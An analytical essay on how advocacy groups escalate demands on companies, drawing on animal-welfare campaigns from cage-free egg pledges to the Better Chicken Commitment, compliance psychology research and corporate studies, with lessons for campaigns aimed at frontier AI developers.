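# From cheap commitments to costly constraints: how campaigners sequence demands on companies, and what this implies for AI developers

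## What escalation means and why a first win might help or hurt

Since the mid-2010s, animal-welfare groups have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. As those pledges came in, the groups also asked for better treatment of chickens raised for meat, including a switch to slower-growing breeds. The egg pledge was easier to ask for. *Better for Animals*, a September 2025 evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, notes that the public readily understands it and that cages are either there or not. The chicken pledge, called the Better Chicken Commitment, bundles several changes. *Corporate Campaigns*, an essay on how much animal campaigners should ask for, observes that every added element makes the investment larger and the demand harder to explain.

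Animal advocates have argued for years about whether winning concessions from companies on eggs made it easier to win them on chickens, or let companies stop at eggs. According to Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, the disagreement is partly ethical and partly about whether small reforms produce momentum or complacency. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, since Harris (2023), in *Corporate campaigns work*, urged people working on AI safety to learn from the animal campaigns.

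An *ask* is the specific change that a campaign demands of a company. A *cheap commitment* is a promise that costs the company little to make and keep, such as publishing a policy. A *costly constraint* is a promise or rule that makes the company give up money, speed or freedom of action. For a *frontier AI developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, a published policy on testing is a cheap commitment, and a binding promise to hold back any model that fails the tests is a costly constraint. The line between the two is not sharp, because a cage-free pledge costs almost nothing on the day a company signs it but real money by the deadline. In a *campaign cycle*, campaigners make an ask, win it, see the company carry it out, and then make the next one. *Escalation* means that each ask requires the company to give up more than the last.

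### When a company gives in

According to a former animal-welfare campaigner, a company concedes when the expected cost of withstanding the campaign is at least as high as the cost of conceding.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, gave this rule a mathematical form. In their model a campaign consists of a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing it, and the company concedes if and only if

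π(new) + r ≥ π(old) − h

Here π(new) is the company's profit if it meets the demand and π(old) is its profit if it carries on as before. The reward r might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone afterwards. The harm h might be a boycott, bad press or protests that put off recruits. For the company to agree, the harm and the reward together must at least equal the profit it gives up. A company that doubts whether the campaigners have the resources to carry out their threats will give less weight to both the harm and the reward.

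To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a campaign threatens a company with an expected loss of 10 units of money and offers no reward. The company will agree to a demand that costs it 4, but it will refuse one that costs 30 and endure the campaign instead.

Suppose the campaigners first win the demand that costs the company 4, then return later with the one that costs 30. The first win has brought them donors and staff, so their threat has grown from 10 to 18. The company and its suppliers have also learned from making the first change, so the cost of the second has fallen from 30 to 16. The company concedes because 18 is more than 16. It would have refused if only the threat had grown (18 against 30) or only the cost had fallen (10 against 16).

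The win could also reduce the threat. If customers decide that the company has dealt with the problem, the expected loss might fall from 10 to 6. That is even further below the 30 needed for the larger ask, and the company would also refuse an ask costing 8, which it would have accepted at the start.

A first win may also neither help nor hurt. In the simplest version of Baron and Diermeier's model, profit falls in a straight line as the company's standards rise, and the campaigners' satisfaction rises in a straight line. The campaigners' best demand is then always the company's current practice plus a fixed step. A first win raises the starting point but doesn't change the size of the next step. Campaigners who could renew a threat of 10 in full each time could then win the 30 in three steps, provided the demand can be split into three equal parts.

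But a company may see this coming. Suppose it expects to lose another 10 to the next campaign if it gives in now, and nothing more if it holds out. Agreeing to the demand that cost 4 now costs 14, so the company refuses. Baron and Diermeier call a similar problem the hold-up problem. If campaigners cannot commit to staying away, a company gains nothing by improving before a campaign starts, because the next demand rises by the same amount. Campaigners can earn a reputation for keeping their word, but another group can still target the company. Escalation is therefore hard to reconcile with the reward in the formula if that reward is a promise not to return.

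Tyler Johnston makes the practical version of this argument in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. When the fast-food chain Popeyes made a pledge on chicken welfare, the group Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. Johnston thinks the praise signalled to Popeyes and its rivals that campaigners reward progress, whereas immediately demanding more would have signalled that they punish companies even when they improve. One reader replied that campaigners could press harder straight after a small victory, then retracted the comment and settled on praising the step, or saying nothing, before pushing harder. That seems right, though it leaves open how long campaigners should wait.

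*Corporate Campaigns* collects studies in which bad publicity cut companies' market value by roughly 1 to 5 per cent. The essay values American food and grocery retail at $750 billion, so a loss of that size across the sector would be between $7.5 billion and $37.5 billion. Moving American egg production out of cages would cost an estimated $6 billion, so on these figures meeting the demand would cost the industry less than the bad publicity. The comparison is very rough because it assumes that campaigns hurt every retailer at once, and because the studies cover only campaigns and scandals notable enough to attract researchers.

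The essay also lists cases that the rule does not cover. Some managers agree with the campaigners and concede even when resisting would be cheaper. Others cannot comply at any price, as when campaigners object to the killing of male chicks and nobody yet has a working alternative.

Conviction can also lead a target to resist. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio tested a similar cost rule, devised by Joseph Luders, on the government of Northern Ireland in 1968. Luders predicts that a target facing high costs from both resisting and conceding will vacillate between token concessions, negotiation and repression. William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs either way but resisted, and lost his cabinet post as a result. Turner and De Fazio suggest that ideology or emotion outweighed the costs. Their case concerns a government, but Luders's prediction about token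 concessions is directly relevant to companies. A cheap commitment won under heavy pressure may be the first step towards a costly constraint, or the company may offer it because it has decided that the constraint is too expensive.

For AI developers, both the cost of conceding to a campaign and the cost of resisting it could be very large. A company can work out in advance what it will cost to change egg suppliers, but the losses from falling behind in a race to build a transformative technology may have no clear upper limit. The same race also makes any delay or scandal that campaigners cause more expensive, so the rule alone is not enough to tell whether campaigns against these companies can work.

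### Four routes to momentum

Consistency is the most familiar reason a first win might help. In experiments, people who have agreed to a small request agree more often to a larger one. Managers who have publicly declared that the welfare of laying hens matters may likewise find it awkward to argue that the welfare of chickens raised for meat does not. Campaigners can use that awkwardness. *Corporate Campaigns* counts a company as more vulnerable when others can show that it does not uphold a value it professes.

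Winning also makes campaigners stronger. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, when its annual budget was $2 million to $2.5 million. For a group of that size, the donations that follow a win could determine whether it can afford a harder campaign.

The first step may make the next one easier because it brings people and knowledge into the company. In Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*, the scholar Brayden King gives the example of social responsibility reports, which often run to 200 or 300 pages. To write one, a company has to hire people who know the subject, often former activists.

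A first win can also create pressure from peers. A company that has conceded bears a cost that its competitors do not, so it wants them to concede too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to make similar changes. A company that expects its rivals to follow has less to lose by agreeing to a more expensive demand.

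### Four routes to lock-in

The danger advocates raise most readily is that a first win will satisfy the public, so that people who were angry about cages hear of a pledge and turn to something else. A partial concession can also divide the campaigners. In November 1968 the Northern Ireland government offered reforms that fell short of universal suffrage in local elections. Turner and De Fazio describe how moderate civil rights groups called a truce while a student-led group planned another march.

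Sunk investment raises the cost of conceding the second ask. A farmer who has borrowed money to rebuild barns to the weaker standard would have to write off some of that investment under a stronger one. In the invented example, the second ask might now cost 40 instead of 30, and the farmer has a reason to lobby against it.

An industry can also set up a rival, weaker standard and point to it whenever campaigners ask for more. The closest parallel in Baron and Diermeier's model is a company that improves a little to avoid becoming a target. In their simplest case, the company can prevent a campaign by making less than half the change the campaign would have demanded, as long as the campaigners honor the bargain by not targeting it.

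Finally, enforcing old pledges can leave campaigners less time to seek new ones. Animal Charity Evaluators counted 1,116 cage-free pledges that fell due at the end of 2025. In September 2025, companies were reporting no progress on 58 per cent of them.

Cheap commitments look especially prone to lock-in. In a list of arguments on both sides, first published in 2017, Sentience Institute notes that companies could grow more resistant after changes that greatly improve their image and cost them little. Such changes also create few of the new suppliers or skills that would make the next step cheaper. A commitment that forces a company to hire experts and collect data is a better first demand than one that a press officer can fulfil alone.

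### Why the evidence is hard to read

Companies that accept a first ask may already have been willing to accept the second. Suppose that 40 out of 100 companies have sympathetic managers or a brand that is easy to damage. All 40 accept the first ask and 30 of them accept the second, while the other 60 refuse both. An observer would find that three-quarters of the companies that accepted the first ask also accepted the second, compared with none of the companies that refused it. The observer might credit the first ask with this difference, even though the 30 companies would have accepted the second ask without it.

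This problem arises in real campaigns. Baron and Diermeier point out that activists choose targets they expect to give way, and *Corporate Campaigns* notes that some companies improve before anyone threatens them. The same sorting can create a false impression of lock-in. Animal Charity Evaluators warns that once the easy companies have signed, campaigners are left with smaller firms or firms that care less about their reputation. A campaign that slows down at that point may only have reached harder targets.

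Timing also misleads. Pledges on meat chickens quickly followed the cage-free pledges of 2015 and 2016. Sentience Institute counts this as evidence of momentum, but growing public concern could have produced both. Some of what is called escalation also happens from one company to the next. The Rainforest Action Network asked each successive target in an industry to do more than the previous ones, which is good evidence that wins strengthen campaigners but little evidence of whether a company that has conceded once will do so again.

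Even a perfect record of who signed what would lack the most important comparison, which is what would have happened if the same campaign had asked for more at the start. In the example of the company facing a loss of 10, suppose campaigners win an ask costing 4, then return two years later and win another costing 5. An opening ask of 9 would have succeeded at once, so starting small delayed them by two years, even though the two wins look like momentum. But campaigners do not know that the figure is 10. If they had guessed 12 and opened there, they would have won nothing. The nearest substitutes for the missing comparison are experiments that assign the small first request at random, and countries or industries where campaigners took different routes towards the same demand.

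## Experiments on small requests and studies of companies after they concede

### The first experiments

Agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the *foot-in-the-door effect*. The name comes from *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), which reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In both, Freedman and Fraser chose at random who would receive a small request first, so the people who received it were on average no more obliging beforehand than the people who didn't.

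For the first experiment, callers from a consumers' group telephoned 156 housewives. Three days later the group asked each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. The share who agreed depended on what had happened in the first call:

| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Caller asked for answers to a short survey, and put the questions to those who agreed | 52.8% |
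| Caller asked for answers, but put no questions even to those who agreed | 33.3% |
| Caller described the group and the survey, and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that these percentages include every woman the callers approached. About a third of the women refused the small request, and none of those later accepted the visit, so nearly 80 per cent of the women who answered the survey must have accepted it. The fair comparison is still 52.8 per cent against 22 per cent, because women who answer a stranger's questions are probably more obliging than average.

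Answering the questions clearly made a difference, but agreeing to answer them may not have, because the gap between 33.3 and 22 per cent is only four or five women in groups of about 39. A company that has signed a pledge but not yet acted on it is more like the women who agreed and were then not asked any questions.

In the second and more famous experiment, researchers asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked them to accept a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of the house for seven to ten days. Fewer than 20 per cent of people who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. In the other three groups that had received a small request,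 47 per cent agreed.

Even a petition about scenery made people more willing to put up a sign about driving. This is encouraging for campaigners who want to follow demands about hens with demands about meat chickens, though the effect was largest when both the cause and the task stayed the same. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* later found that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue.

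The yard-sign study does not show that *agreeing* to the small request made the difference. Freedman and Fraser did not report how many residents agreed to it, only that the groups differed little, and they again counted everyone they had approached, so being asked may have been enough. The sample was also small, at 112 people, and the researchers assigned whole blocks to each condition, so neighbours were not independent.

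### Consistency and licensing in later experiments

Other psychologists have found the opposite pattern, *moral licensing*, in which people behave worse after a good deed, apparently because they feel it entitles them to. In the best-known case, Monin and Miller (2001) gave people a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. Those people were then more likely to favour a white or male candidate in an imaginary hiring decision.

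In 2024, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined both kinds of research. They gathered 217 results from 31,242 participants who had done, remembered or imagined a good deed before facing another moral choice. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit that makes different experiments comparable. Across all the results the average was 0.04 in the direction of licensing, which is indistinguishable from zero. That average hides two literatures that point in opposite directions:

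| Type of study | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door studies with requests to help others | 37 | 0.44 towards consistency |
| Other studies where the second choice was a good deed | 109 | 0.03 towards licensing |
| Studies where the second choice was a bad deed, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 towards licensing |

An effect of 0.44 is substantial. If 30 per cent of people would ordinarily agree to a request, an effect of this size means roughly 49 per cent would agree to it after a smaller request.

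The licensing figure is much less reliable. Researchers tend not to publish experiments that find nothing, and when Ferguson and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to about zero. A large replication of Monin and Miller's result found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original, and three other well-known licensing results failed to replicate. Two earlier meta-analyses had put licensing at just over 0.3, but they included only experiments in which researchers had predicted it. Correcting for unpublished results barely changed the foot-in-the-door effect. But many of the foot-in-the-door studies are old and small, and Ferguson and colleagues could find no unpublished ones to add, so they allow that 0.44 may be too high.

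Foot-in-the-door experiments also resemble campaigns more closely than the other experiments do, because someone asks for help, gets it, and then asks for more of the same kind. When nobody escalated the request in this way, one good deed did not change the likelihood of another. If licensing does exist, it appears as new bad behaviour rather than a refusal to do more good. The danger for campaigners would then be a company that keeps its egg pledge but feels freer to behave badly elsewhere.

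*Self-perception* is the usual explanation for why people who agree to a small request later agree to a larger one. People infer what they are like from what they have done, so someone who has helped a cause concludes that she is the kind of person who helps. On this account, people learn nothing about themselves from an action that involves no sacrifice, so a trivial first request should have little effect. Ferguson and colleagues cite an earlier review of foot-in-the-door studies, by Burger (1999), in which larger first requests worked better than smaller ones. Their own data support the explanation less clearly. Real good deeds led to more consistency than imagined ones, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for the fact that foot-in-the-door studies always use real deeds. Still, Burger's finding and the soap survey both suggest that a first request should require the company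 to do something.

### Whether a promise made under pressure changes minds

Another explanation for consistency is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs, which they can relieve by changing the belief. If the theory is right, threats have a drawback for campaigners, because a manager who gives in to one can attribute her action to the threat. She then has no conflict to resolve, and her opinions should stay the same.

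Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment with 30 students who opposed banning alcohol on campus. In that experiment, those who wrote an essay in favour of a ban changed their minds far more if the experimenter stressed that they were free to refuse. In the new study, some participants wrote an essay against their own views after being reminded that they could refuse, some were simply told to write one, and some chose to write on a neutral subject.

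The reminder made no significant difference. Vaidis told the Association for Psychological Science that "we did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change". But people who had argued against their own views shifted towards the position they had written in favour of, compared with people who had written on the neutral subject.

This result weakens dissonance as an explanation of consistency, since free choice was supposed to produce the discomfort. It doesn't undermine the foot-in-the-door results, which measure what people agree to and not why. It is also mildly encouraging for campaigners who win by threats, because making the case for a position seems to move people towards it even when they had little choice. A company that has to explain its new policy to suppliers and shareholders may therefore persuade some of its own staff, although the experiment measured only individuals'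 attitudes shortly after they wrote an essay.

### Asking for more first

Campaigners can also do the reverse by opening with a large request they expect the target to refuse and then making a smaller one. Psychologists call this *door-in-the-face*. It is supposed to work through reciprocity, because the asker has given ground and the other person feels obliged to do the same. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the smaller request must follow straight away. The technique fails if a different person makes the smaller request or if the two requests concern unrelated causes.

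Those conditions limit the use of door-in-the-face in campaigns. A radical group's demand to end animal farming, followed a year later by a moderate group's request for bigger cages, would not meet them. The radicals might still help the moderates by making them look reasonable, but through a different mechanism. Door-in-the-face also helps to win the smaller request, whereas foot-in-the-door helps to win the larger one. A group that opens with a large demand and settles for a small one still has to decide how to get the rest.

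Simply Psychology also states that foot-in-the-door fails when the same person makes both requests. That rule looks too strict, since the women in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment heard from the same consumers' group both times.

### Why a company is not a person

These experiments all studied individuals, usually over minutes or weeks. A chief executive who signs a pledge may leave long before it falls due, and her successor never agreed to it. The board that approves the next decision may include nobody who approved the last one. A company has no single self-image to protect, so we cannot simply apply the self-perception explanation to companies.

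Other things can have the same effect. A published statement stays on the record after its author leaves. The experts a company hires to write its reports depend for their jobs on the subject remaining important. Outsiders can accuse the company of hypocrisy, which may hurt it even if nobody inside feels inconsistent.

It is uncertain how much people fear looking like hypocrites. Some theorists predict that nobody will use a good deed as a licence for an obvious wrong of the same kind, because the contradiction would be too plain. Ferguson and colleagues found a licensing effect of 0.25 across 22 results even in such cases, but it again fell to about zero after correction for missing studies. Only five experiments met a stricter test for such cases, too few to settle the question. Participants in experiments also do not usually face a campaign group that can publicise their inconsistency.

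Nike shows how these substitutes might work together. For decades activists accused the company of using sweatshops, and it replied that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited its factories over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual responsibility report and set up a board committee on the subject with four independent directors. McDonnell, King and Soule describe this history in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015) and ask whether it is typical.

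### What 300 large companies did

McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. They examined whether companies became more open to activists' later demands after publishing a social responsibility report or setting up a board committee on social issues. A company under attack might take either step to protect its image, and both are cheap commitments in the sense used here.

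To measure openness, they used shareholder proposals on social issues. An activist who owns $2,000 of stock for a year can submit one for a vote at the company's annual meeting. The company can agree to the proposal, in which case the activist withdraws it. It can let shareholders vote, or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. If P is the number of proposals the company agrees to in a year, N the number it tries to exclude and V the total, its score is

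(P² − PN) / V² when P is greater than N

(PN − N²) / V² when N is greater than P

and zero when they are equal. A company that agrees to everything scores 1, and one that fights everything scores −1. A company that receives four proposals, agrees to three and fights one scores (9 − 3) / 16, or about 0.38.

Pressure came before the defensive steps. Each extra boycott or shareholder proposal raised a company's odds of starting a responsibility report the following year by about 16 per cent, and its odds of creating a committee by about 26 per cent. No company in the sample abandoned its report or committee.

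McDonnell and colleagues then paired each of 121 adoptions with a company that looked equally likely to adopt that year but did not. They compared scores from the year before with scores from the year after. The adopters ended up 0.232 points more receptive relative to their matches, and a gap of similar size remained four years later.

Most of that gap came from the matched companies becoming *less* receptive, by about 0.147 points, which leaves a rise of only about 0.085 among the adopters. On these numbers, a report or a committee did more to keep a company from becoming less receptive to activists than to make it more receptive. That would still be valuable to a campaigner who plans to return.

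Several things weaken the result as evidence for escalation. A new chief executive who wanted better relations with activists might both set up a committee and accept more proposals, and matching companies on size, status and past attacks would not account for this. McDonnell and colleagues tried to rule out a general change in attitude by checking whether outside ratings of the adopters' social performance improved more than those of their matches, and found that they did not. This supports the claim that the committee or report itself made the difference, but it is also discouraging, because the companies became more receptive to activists without, as far as the raters could tell, behaving any better.

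The proposals may also have asked for little. In the sample, 194 of them requested a responsibility report or a fuller one. A company that publishes a report and then agrees to add a chapter on water use has made two small commitments, but the score does not distinguish the second from agreeing to close a plant. The score also misses delayed concessions. McDonald's shareholders voted down a proposal to replace foam cups in 2011, but Kellogg Insight reports that the company was using paper cups in its American stores within two years. The score would count that proposal as neutral because it went to a vote.

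The study also does not examine companies that had conceded to a campaign. Only three companies first published a report in the year after a shareholder proposal asked for one, and no proposal asked for a committee. The companies chose these steps themselves, as a defence. McDonnell and colleagues had evidence that a symbolic gesture can come to have real consequences, because it gives activists information and makes particular directors responsible for the subject. It is reasonable to guess that a concession won by activists works the same way, but their data cannot test this.

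Openness can also attract more demands. In the same sample, companies with a positive score received an average of 0.63 social proposals a year, against 0.30 for neutral companies, which scored zero. The most resistant companies received 1.46. A later paper, *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), argues that activists single out companies at both extremes. Size explains some of this, since neutral companies were the smallest, but a manager could fairly conclude from these numbers that giving in attracts more demands. That fear is behind the hold-up problem, and McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it may already have had an effect. They cite evidence that companies were trying to exclude more proposals by 2008, and wonder whether receptive companies were becoming less open because they had received too many demands.

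McDonnell and colleagues note that activists who work with a company's committee and help with its reports may themselves become less radical and soften their demands, but the researchers did not test this.

### Voluntary rules and support for law

A first win may also affect people outside the company and the campaign. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, and asked about their support for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter law in all three groups.

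These are answers to survey questions, and a real campaign could remind people of what a voluntary programme leaves out. But the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Campaigners want every company to sign because each one concedes more easily when its rivals do too, yet full participation may persuade voters and officials that the promise doesn't need to become law.

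## From cage-free eggs to slower-growing chickens

### The cage-free pledges

In the decade before 2015, American campaigners started by persuading fast-food chains such as Burger King and IHOP to buy 2 to 5 per cent of their eggs from cage-free hens. According to Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, those pledges led egg producers to build some cage-free capacity, which made it easier to expand later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave $3 million to the groups behind the next, much larger round of pledges, but it acknowledges that much or all of that round may have been inevitable once the first big companies had signed.

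The larger round began in early 2015 with the caterers Aramark and Sodexo. McDonald's followed in September, then Taco Bell, Wendy's and other fast-food chains. Walmart and the rest of the 25 largest American grocers joined in 2016. Most farm-animal groups had agreed to campaign on cages alone, and they targeted one sector at a time so that each company would feel pressure from its direct competitors. Over 200 companies pledged to go cage-free, and most of the big chains promised to finish by about 2025, according to *Cage free in the US*, a review of their progress by that year.

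The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that the pledges would cover about 225 million hens, or 70 per cent of the non-organic flock. The cage-free share of all American hens rose from 12.7 per cent at the end of 2015 to 33.6 per cent in 2021 and 46.4 per cent in March 2026, according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). On 1 July USDA (2026) reported 148.8 million cage-free hens. USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the number of hens laying eggs for eating at 312 million on the same date, so the share had reached nearly 48 per cent. In Europe it has risen from 42 to 64 per cent over the course of the campaigns, according to Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025). (Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.)

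These changes are large but fall well short of the promises. The United States has about 127 million non-organic cage-free hens, little more than half of the 225 million the pledges implied.

The pledges do not explain the whole rise either. Ten states have passed cage-free laws, according to The Humane League's *The 2026 Eggsposé* (2026), and Open Philanthropy has suggested that such laws may account for much of the progress at large American companies. Bird flu also raised the cage-free share without any company changing its suppliers, because in the first three months of 2026 farmers lost 7.8 per cent of their caged hens to it and only 1.8 per cent of their non-organic cage-free hens.

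Compassion in World Farming, an animal-welfare group, tracks companies' progress on cage-free eggs in a survey called EggTrack. Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* reports the 2026 results. On average, companies' eggs were 85 per cent cage-free worldwide, 94 per cent in Europe and 97 per cent in the UK. Yet companies had fully met only 48 per cent of the 415 pledges that fell due in 2025, and had withdrawn 50 of the 852 pledges in the survey. The averages can be this high with so few pledges met because a company at 97 per cent has still not met its pledge, and because the averages leave out companies that report nothing.

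Campaigners have had to keep pressing companies to honor their pledges. An employee of The Humane League, one of the main campaign groups, wrote in reply to *Cage free in the US* that the group enforces pledges with the same kinds of campaigns it used to win them. It goes public only when private talks fail, and it sometimes agrees to take down its campaign material if the company publishes its progress.

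### What the Better Chicken Commitment requires

In 2017, with the egg pledges still spreading, a coalition of European groups launched the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC). Compassion in World Farming's *About Chickens* and World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment* set out what a company promises to do by 2026:

- **Breed:** use slower-growing breeds that pass a welfare assessment designed by the RSPCA, a British animal charity.
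- **Space:** keep no more than 30 kilograms of chicken on each square metre of floor.
- **Light and surroundings:** provide at least 50 lux of light, including natural light, with two metres of perch and two materials to peck at for every 1,000 birds.
- **Slaughter:** stun the birds with gas, or electrically without first turning them upside down while conscious.
- **Housing and air:** use no cages or multi-tier systems, and meet European welfare law and limits on air quality wherever the birds live.
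- **Checks:** pay outside auditors and publish progress every year.

Campaigners consider breed the most important of these. A conventional meat chicken reaches slaughter weight in just over a month, and its legs, heart and lungs often cannot keep up with its growth. World Animal Protection argues that a bird that can barely walk benefits little from a perch or extra space.

Over 410 companies have signed in Europe, many of them within three years of the launch, when the deadline was still far off and signing brought immediate good publicity. KFC signed in 2019. The following year, Tracey Jones of Compassion in World Farming called the company "a shining example of leadership", according to Footprint's *The battle for the future of chicken welfare*.

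### What the two demands cost

The egg demand was not obviously cheaper per egg than the chicken demand was per kilogram. Raising chickens to the full BCC standard costs about 15 per cent more than conventional methods, according to the British retail magazine The Grocer. There is no equally direct figure for eggs, but shop prices give a rough idea. In the six weeks to 27 March 2026, American supermarkets advertised brown cage-free eggs at 25 to 80 per cent more than white caged ones, according to the USDA. Shop prices are a poor guide to production costs, however, because shops add their own margins and discount eggs heavily before Easter. For example, BCC chicken costs £5.25 a kilogram at M&S, while standard chicken elsewhere costs £3 to £3.50, a much bigger gap than 15 per cent.

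The demands differ in how much they matter to the company. Most restaurants spend little on eggs, so even a large premium adds little to their total costs. Shoppers may not notice it either. *EggTrack 2024 highlights cage free progress in Europe* (2024), by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, estimates that cage-free eggs add 6p to a British household's weekly shop. But chicken is the main thing KFC and Nando's sell, so a 15 per cent increase in its cost matters much more to them.

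The industry's figures concern output more than price. AVEC, which represents European poultry producers, calculates that a switch to slower-growing breeds across Europe would cut production by 44 per cent. It also estimates that these birds cause 24.4 per cent more greenhouse gas emissions and need 34.5 per cent more water. Compassion in World Farming objects in its *Industry News* that the AVEC study does not properly count the benefits. Campaigners say these include fewer deaths on the farm, fewer damaged carcasses and less antibiotic use.

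A calculation for a single shed gives a similar loss of output. Lowering the density from 38 to 30 kilograms per square metre cuts each batch of chickens by 21 per cent. If the birds then take 50 days to grow instead of 35 (figures chosen for illustration), the farmer also raises 30 per cent fewer batches, and total output falls by about 45 per cent. New sheds could make up the loss, but British planning rules make them hard to build. Industry sources told Footprint that campaigners for slower-growing breeds generally oppose more sheds too.

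Some of the changes campaigners demand are also easier to reverse than others. According to The Grocer, a farm can add space and enrichment fairly quickly and remove them if the market changes, whereas a new breed is a long-term commitment.

### Which parts of the pledge companies carried out

Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates work for The Humane League UK, the British branch of the campaign group. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, compare British chicken production before and after the campaign:

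| | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 38 kg per square metre for about 95% of production | 30 kg per square metre for about 80% |
| Natural light and enrichment | Neither for the vast majority of birds | Both for about 95% of birds |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% | About 10% |
| Chickens killed each year | About 1 billion | Over 1.2 billion |

Even the small gain on breed may be overstated. Footprint, drawing on industry sources, puts slower-growing birds at about 5 per cent of British production in 2026, which would mean almost no change since 2017. On either estimate, the number of fast-growing birds has gone up because people are eating more chicken. By The Humane League UK's own figures, it rose from roughly 950 million a year to nearly 1.1 billion.

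The same order appears in ChickenTrack, Compassion in World Farming's annual survey of companies that have signed. In the 2025 edition, published in March 2026, companies had made the most progress on natural light, enrichment and slaughter, and had found space and breed the hardest, according to Ethical Marketing News' *ChickenTrack 2025 Shows Steady Progress on Broiler Welfare*.

That edition covered 107 of the most influential signatories. These were their results on space and breed:

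| Progress reported | Space | Breed |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the company's chicken | 17 companies | 9 companies |
| Less than a tenth | 24 companies | 36 companies |

Seventeen companies, including Burger King and the caterer Compass Group, had made no progress on breed, and KFC in the UK and Ireland had reached 0.7 per cent. Another 31 of the 107 reported nothing on any part of the commitment, so overall progress is probably worse than reported. TGI Fridays reported in 2023 that 80 per cent of its British chicken had natural light and enrichment, but by 2025 it was among the companies not reporting.

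Space is the part of the BCC that has improved fastest in Britain. The average for the UK companies in the survey rose from 38 per cent in 2024 to 68 per cent in 2025, according to Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025*. But much of the change in British farming began with Sainsbury's, which has not signed the BCC. It adopted the limit of 30 kilograms per square metre in 2023, and seven more of the country's 12 major supermarkets followed. The Humane League UK estimates that the supermarkets' move affects about 900 million chickens a year, and credits BCC campaigning with the improvement. This is plausible, since campaigners had made 30 kilograms the recognised standard, and it would mean that they won the change partly from companies that had made them no commitment.

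A company can switch to cage-free eggs and still drop its commitment on chicken breeds. The Restaurant Group, which owns Wagamama, finished moving to cage-free eggs sometime after 2023, then withdrew from the chicken pledge in February 2026.

### Eight companies leave together

The Restaurant Group was one of eight companies, with 18 restaurant brands between them, that left the BCC that month. The others included Nando's, Yum! Brands (which owns KFC and Pizza Hut), the British operators of Burger King, Popeyes and Wingstop, and the owner of Bella Italia. They set up the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which aims to balance chicken welfare against carbon emissions and supply. The Forum does not require members to change breeds. They will still report on welfare, but with more freedom over how they do it.

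Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge* quotes the official reasons, which came from the trade body UKHospitality. The group argued that slower-growing birds would increase emissions and water use, and would reduce the supply of chicken when demand was soaring.

People close to the Forum gave Footprint a fuller account, on condition of anonymity. Covid, inflation and higher taxes had left restaurants with less money than when they signed. British farms meet only about 70 per cent of the country's demand for poultry, and supermarkets buy a large share of what those farms produce. Supermarkets can sell cheap and expensive chicken side by side, which restaurants cannot easily do. Even KFC buys only about 3 per cent of Britain's chicken, so no single chain can persuade farmers to change. Companies had signed because they expected the whole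 market to change, which one adviser said had not happened.

Campaigners replied that the real reason was money. Compassion in World Farming said BCC chicken was available and supply would grow as retailers such as M&S expanded. It pointed to the supermarket Waitrose, which raised the share of its chicken meeting the breed requirement from 14 to 100 per cent in one year. It had also offered companies more time, which one industry consultant dismissed as "kicking the can down the road".

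The companies' carbon argument is the weaker one. Nando's' *What's our connection to the Better Chicken Commitment?* claims that changing breeds would "almost double the carbon footprint" of its chicken, but the AVEC study that the Forum itself cited puts the increase at 24.4 per cent.

The argument about supply is harder to dismiss. KFC cannot buy slower-growing chickens if farmers are not raising them, and farmers will not start without committed buyers. Compassion in World Farming planned to get enough companies to pledge at once that farmers would have the confidence to invest. Each company that abandons its pledge makes farmers less likely to do so, which means the Forum's members have added to the shortage they complain of. Waitrose shows that a determined buyer can find the birds, but it is a small supermarket whose customers will pay more.

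Leaving as a group was probably easier than leaving alone, because campaigners had to divide their attention among eight companies. Peer pressure, which had helped spread the cage-free pledges, now encouraged companies to leave. The Forum also gives its members a weaker standard to point to when campaigners ask for more, which is one way lock-in can happen.

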